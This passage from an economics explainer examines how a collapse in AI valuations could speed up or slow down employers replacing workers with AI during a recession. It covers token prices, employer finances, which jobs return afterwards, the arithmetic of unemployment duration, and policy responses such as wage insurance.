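| Slump, after a price war | $400,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | +$100,000 |
| Slump, after suppliers raise prices | $400,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |

If a price war made the AI system cheaper, the insurer would replace some workers it would otherwise keep. It would gain $50,000 from buying the system even in a good year, so these workers could lose their jobs to cheap AI without a recession.

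The price of using AI had fallen a long way before the 2026 sell-off. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. But employers want newer systems, and those that carry out long tasks by themselves use far more tokens. If the price of a token halves but a task takes five times as many tokens, the task costs two and a half times as much.

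Some current prices may also be too low to last. Many AI developers lose money, and investors cover those losses. Suppose a developer charges $100 a month for a service that costs $150 to run. When investors stop paying, it must raise the price or close. But a bust could also make computing cheaper. If the cost of running the service fell by 40 percent, to $90, the developer could keep charging $100. It is hard to tell how many services are priced below their running costs, because developers also lose money on building new models, which they could stop doing while still running the old ones.

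The failure of an AI supplier would disrupt its customers, but most could find another supplier. A buyer might take over the failed company's models, and some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Customers would still have to test the replacement and connect it to their systems, which would take time and money during a recession. Some would put this off, and the workers they would have replaced with AI would keep their jobs longer.

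Whether employers replace workers with AI also depends on their finances. An employer has to pay for the AI system and survive the business it loses in the recession before it saves anything in wages. A midsize company whose lender has refused to renew its loan may be unable to do that, even if the system would pay for itself within a year. This is less of an obstacle for AI than for factory robots, because firms can rent most AI by the month.

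The four causes of a fall in AI valuations would therefore affect workers differently.

| Why AI valuations fell | AI that employers could buy | Likely effect on replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AI is less useful than investors hoped | Possibly cheap, but able to do fewer jobs | Slower than employers had planned |
| Competition removes the profits | Capable and cheap | Faster, especially at firms that already use AI |
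| Interest rates rise or funding dries up | Capable, but from fewer suppliers and perhaps at higher prices | Slower at first, faster once credit returns |
| Political, legal or company shock | Depends on the shock; limits on data centres would make computing scarce | Slower if AI becomes scarce, otherwise little change |

Some workers could still lose their jobs to AI in the first row's scenario. The technology could fall far short of the enormous profits investors had hoped for and still be good enough to answer routine customer emails.

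OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 fits the first two rows equally well. Data on both prices and usage could help distinguish between them. If customers were using much more AI and paying less for each task, competition would be the likely cause, and a recession would be more dangerous for office workers. If usage had also stopped growing, disappointment with AI would be the more likely cause.

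The speed of any replacement would depend on how many firms were already using AI. At the end of 2025, fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it in any part of their business. The share was higher among large firms and has probably grown since. Firms that already use AI could dismiss people within weeks of a fall in sales, in the way Gopinath described. The rest would first have to adopt it, so most of their automation would come during the recovery, when they decided whom to rehire.

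### Which jobs would come back

A waiter who loses his job because diners are saving money has a good chance of finding similar work, because his old restaurant or a competitor will hire when customers return. But a claims handler laid off after his employer automated half of its claims may never find a similar job, even in a strong economy.

Official statistics separate people on temporary layoff, who expect their employer to call them back, from people who have lost their jobs permanently. They don't show whether an occupation will recover. A waiter whose restaurant has closed counts as a permanent job loser even if restaurants will later need as many waiters as before. Employers may not know which jobs will return either. A company that dismisses twenty office workers to save money may plan to rehire them all and then find that it can manage with twelve.

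The difference matters because long spells out of work raise unemployment even if nobody else loses a job. When the number of unemployed people is steady,

number of unemployed people = people who become unemployed each month × average months they stay unemployed

If 1.7 million people become unemployed each month and stay unemployed for four months on average, 6.8 million are unemployed at any given time, close to the actual number in November 2026. If the average rises to six months, 10.2 million are unemployed and the unemployment rate goes from about 4 to 6 percent, even though employers dismiss no more people than before.

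How long people stay unemployed has varied widely across past recessions. Most people unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff, and the unemployment rate fell from 14.8 percent to below 7 percent within six months. But in the spring of 2010, more than four in ten unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Weak demand was a large part of the reason, so automation cannot explain all of the delay in returning to work.

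In the high case for a 30 percent fall in share prices, about 3.4 million more people become unemployed. If demand recovered fully but a fifth of their jobs did not come back, 680,000 people (0.4 percent of the labour force) would need a different kind of work. If half the jobs did not come back, 1.7 million people (1 percent) would need one. Most would eventually find work, often at lower pay, so the unemployment rate would fall more slowly than after an ordinary recession but would not stay high permanently.

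Finding new work is harder when many people have to do it at once. If automation spreads gradually, a few claims handlers retrain each year and employers can absorb them. If it comes in a burst, thousands of people with the same outdated skills apply for the same jobs. Hershbein and Kahn's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* (Upjohn Institute) emphasises this problem.

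Some people who lose their jobs stop looking for work. Hershbein and Kahn cite Foote and Ryan's finding that mid-skilled workers were the most likely to leave the labour force after losing their jobs. The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking, so it can return to normal even though many of the lost jobs have not come back. The share of working-age people who have a job would be a better guide.

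Interest rate cuts would help the waiter more than the claims handler. For people like her, Gopinath recommended training, more generous unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Longer benefits might prolong unemployment, as Mitman and Rabinovich argued, but they also give people time to find work that suits their skills. Gopinath also wanted governments to reconsider existing tax rules, because the United States and several other countries tax equipment that replaces workers more lightly than equipment that helps them. She stopped short of calling for a special tax on AI, an idea that Bill Gates has since supported.
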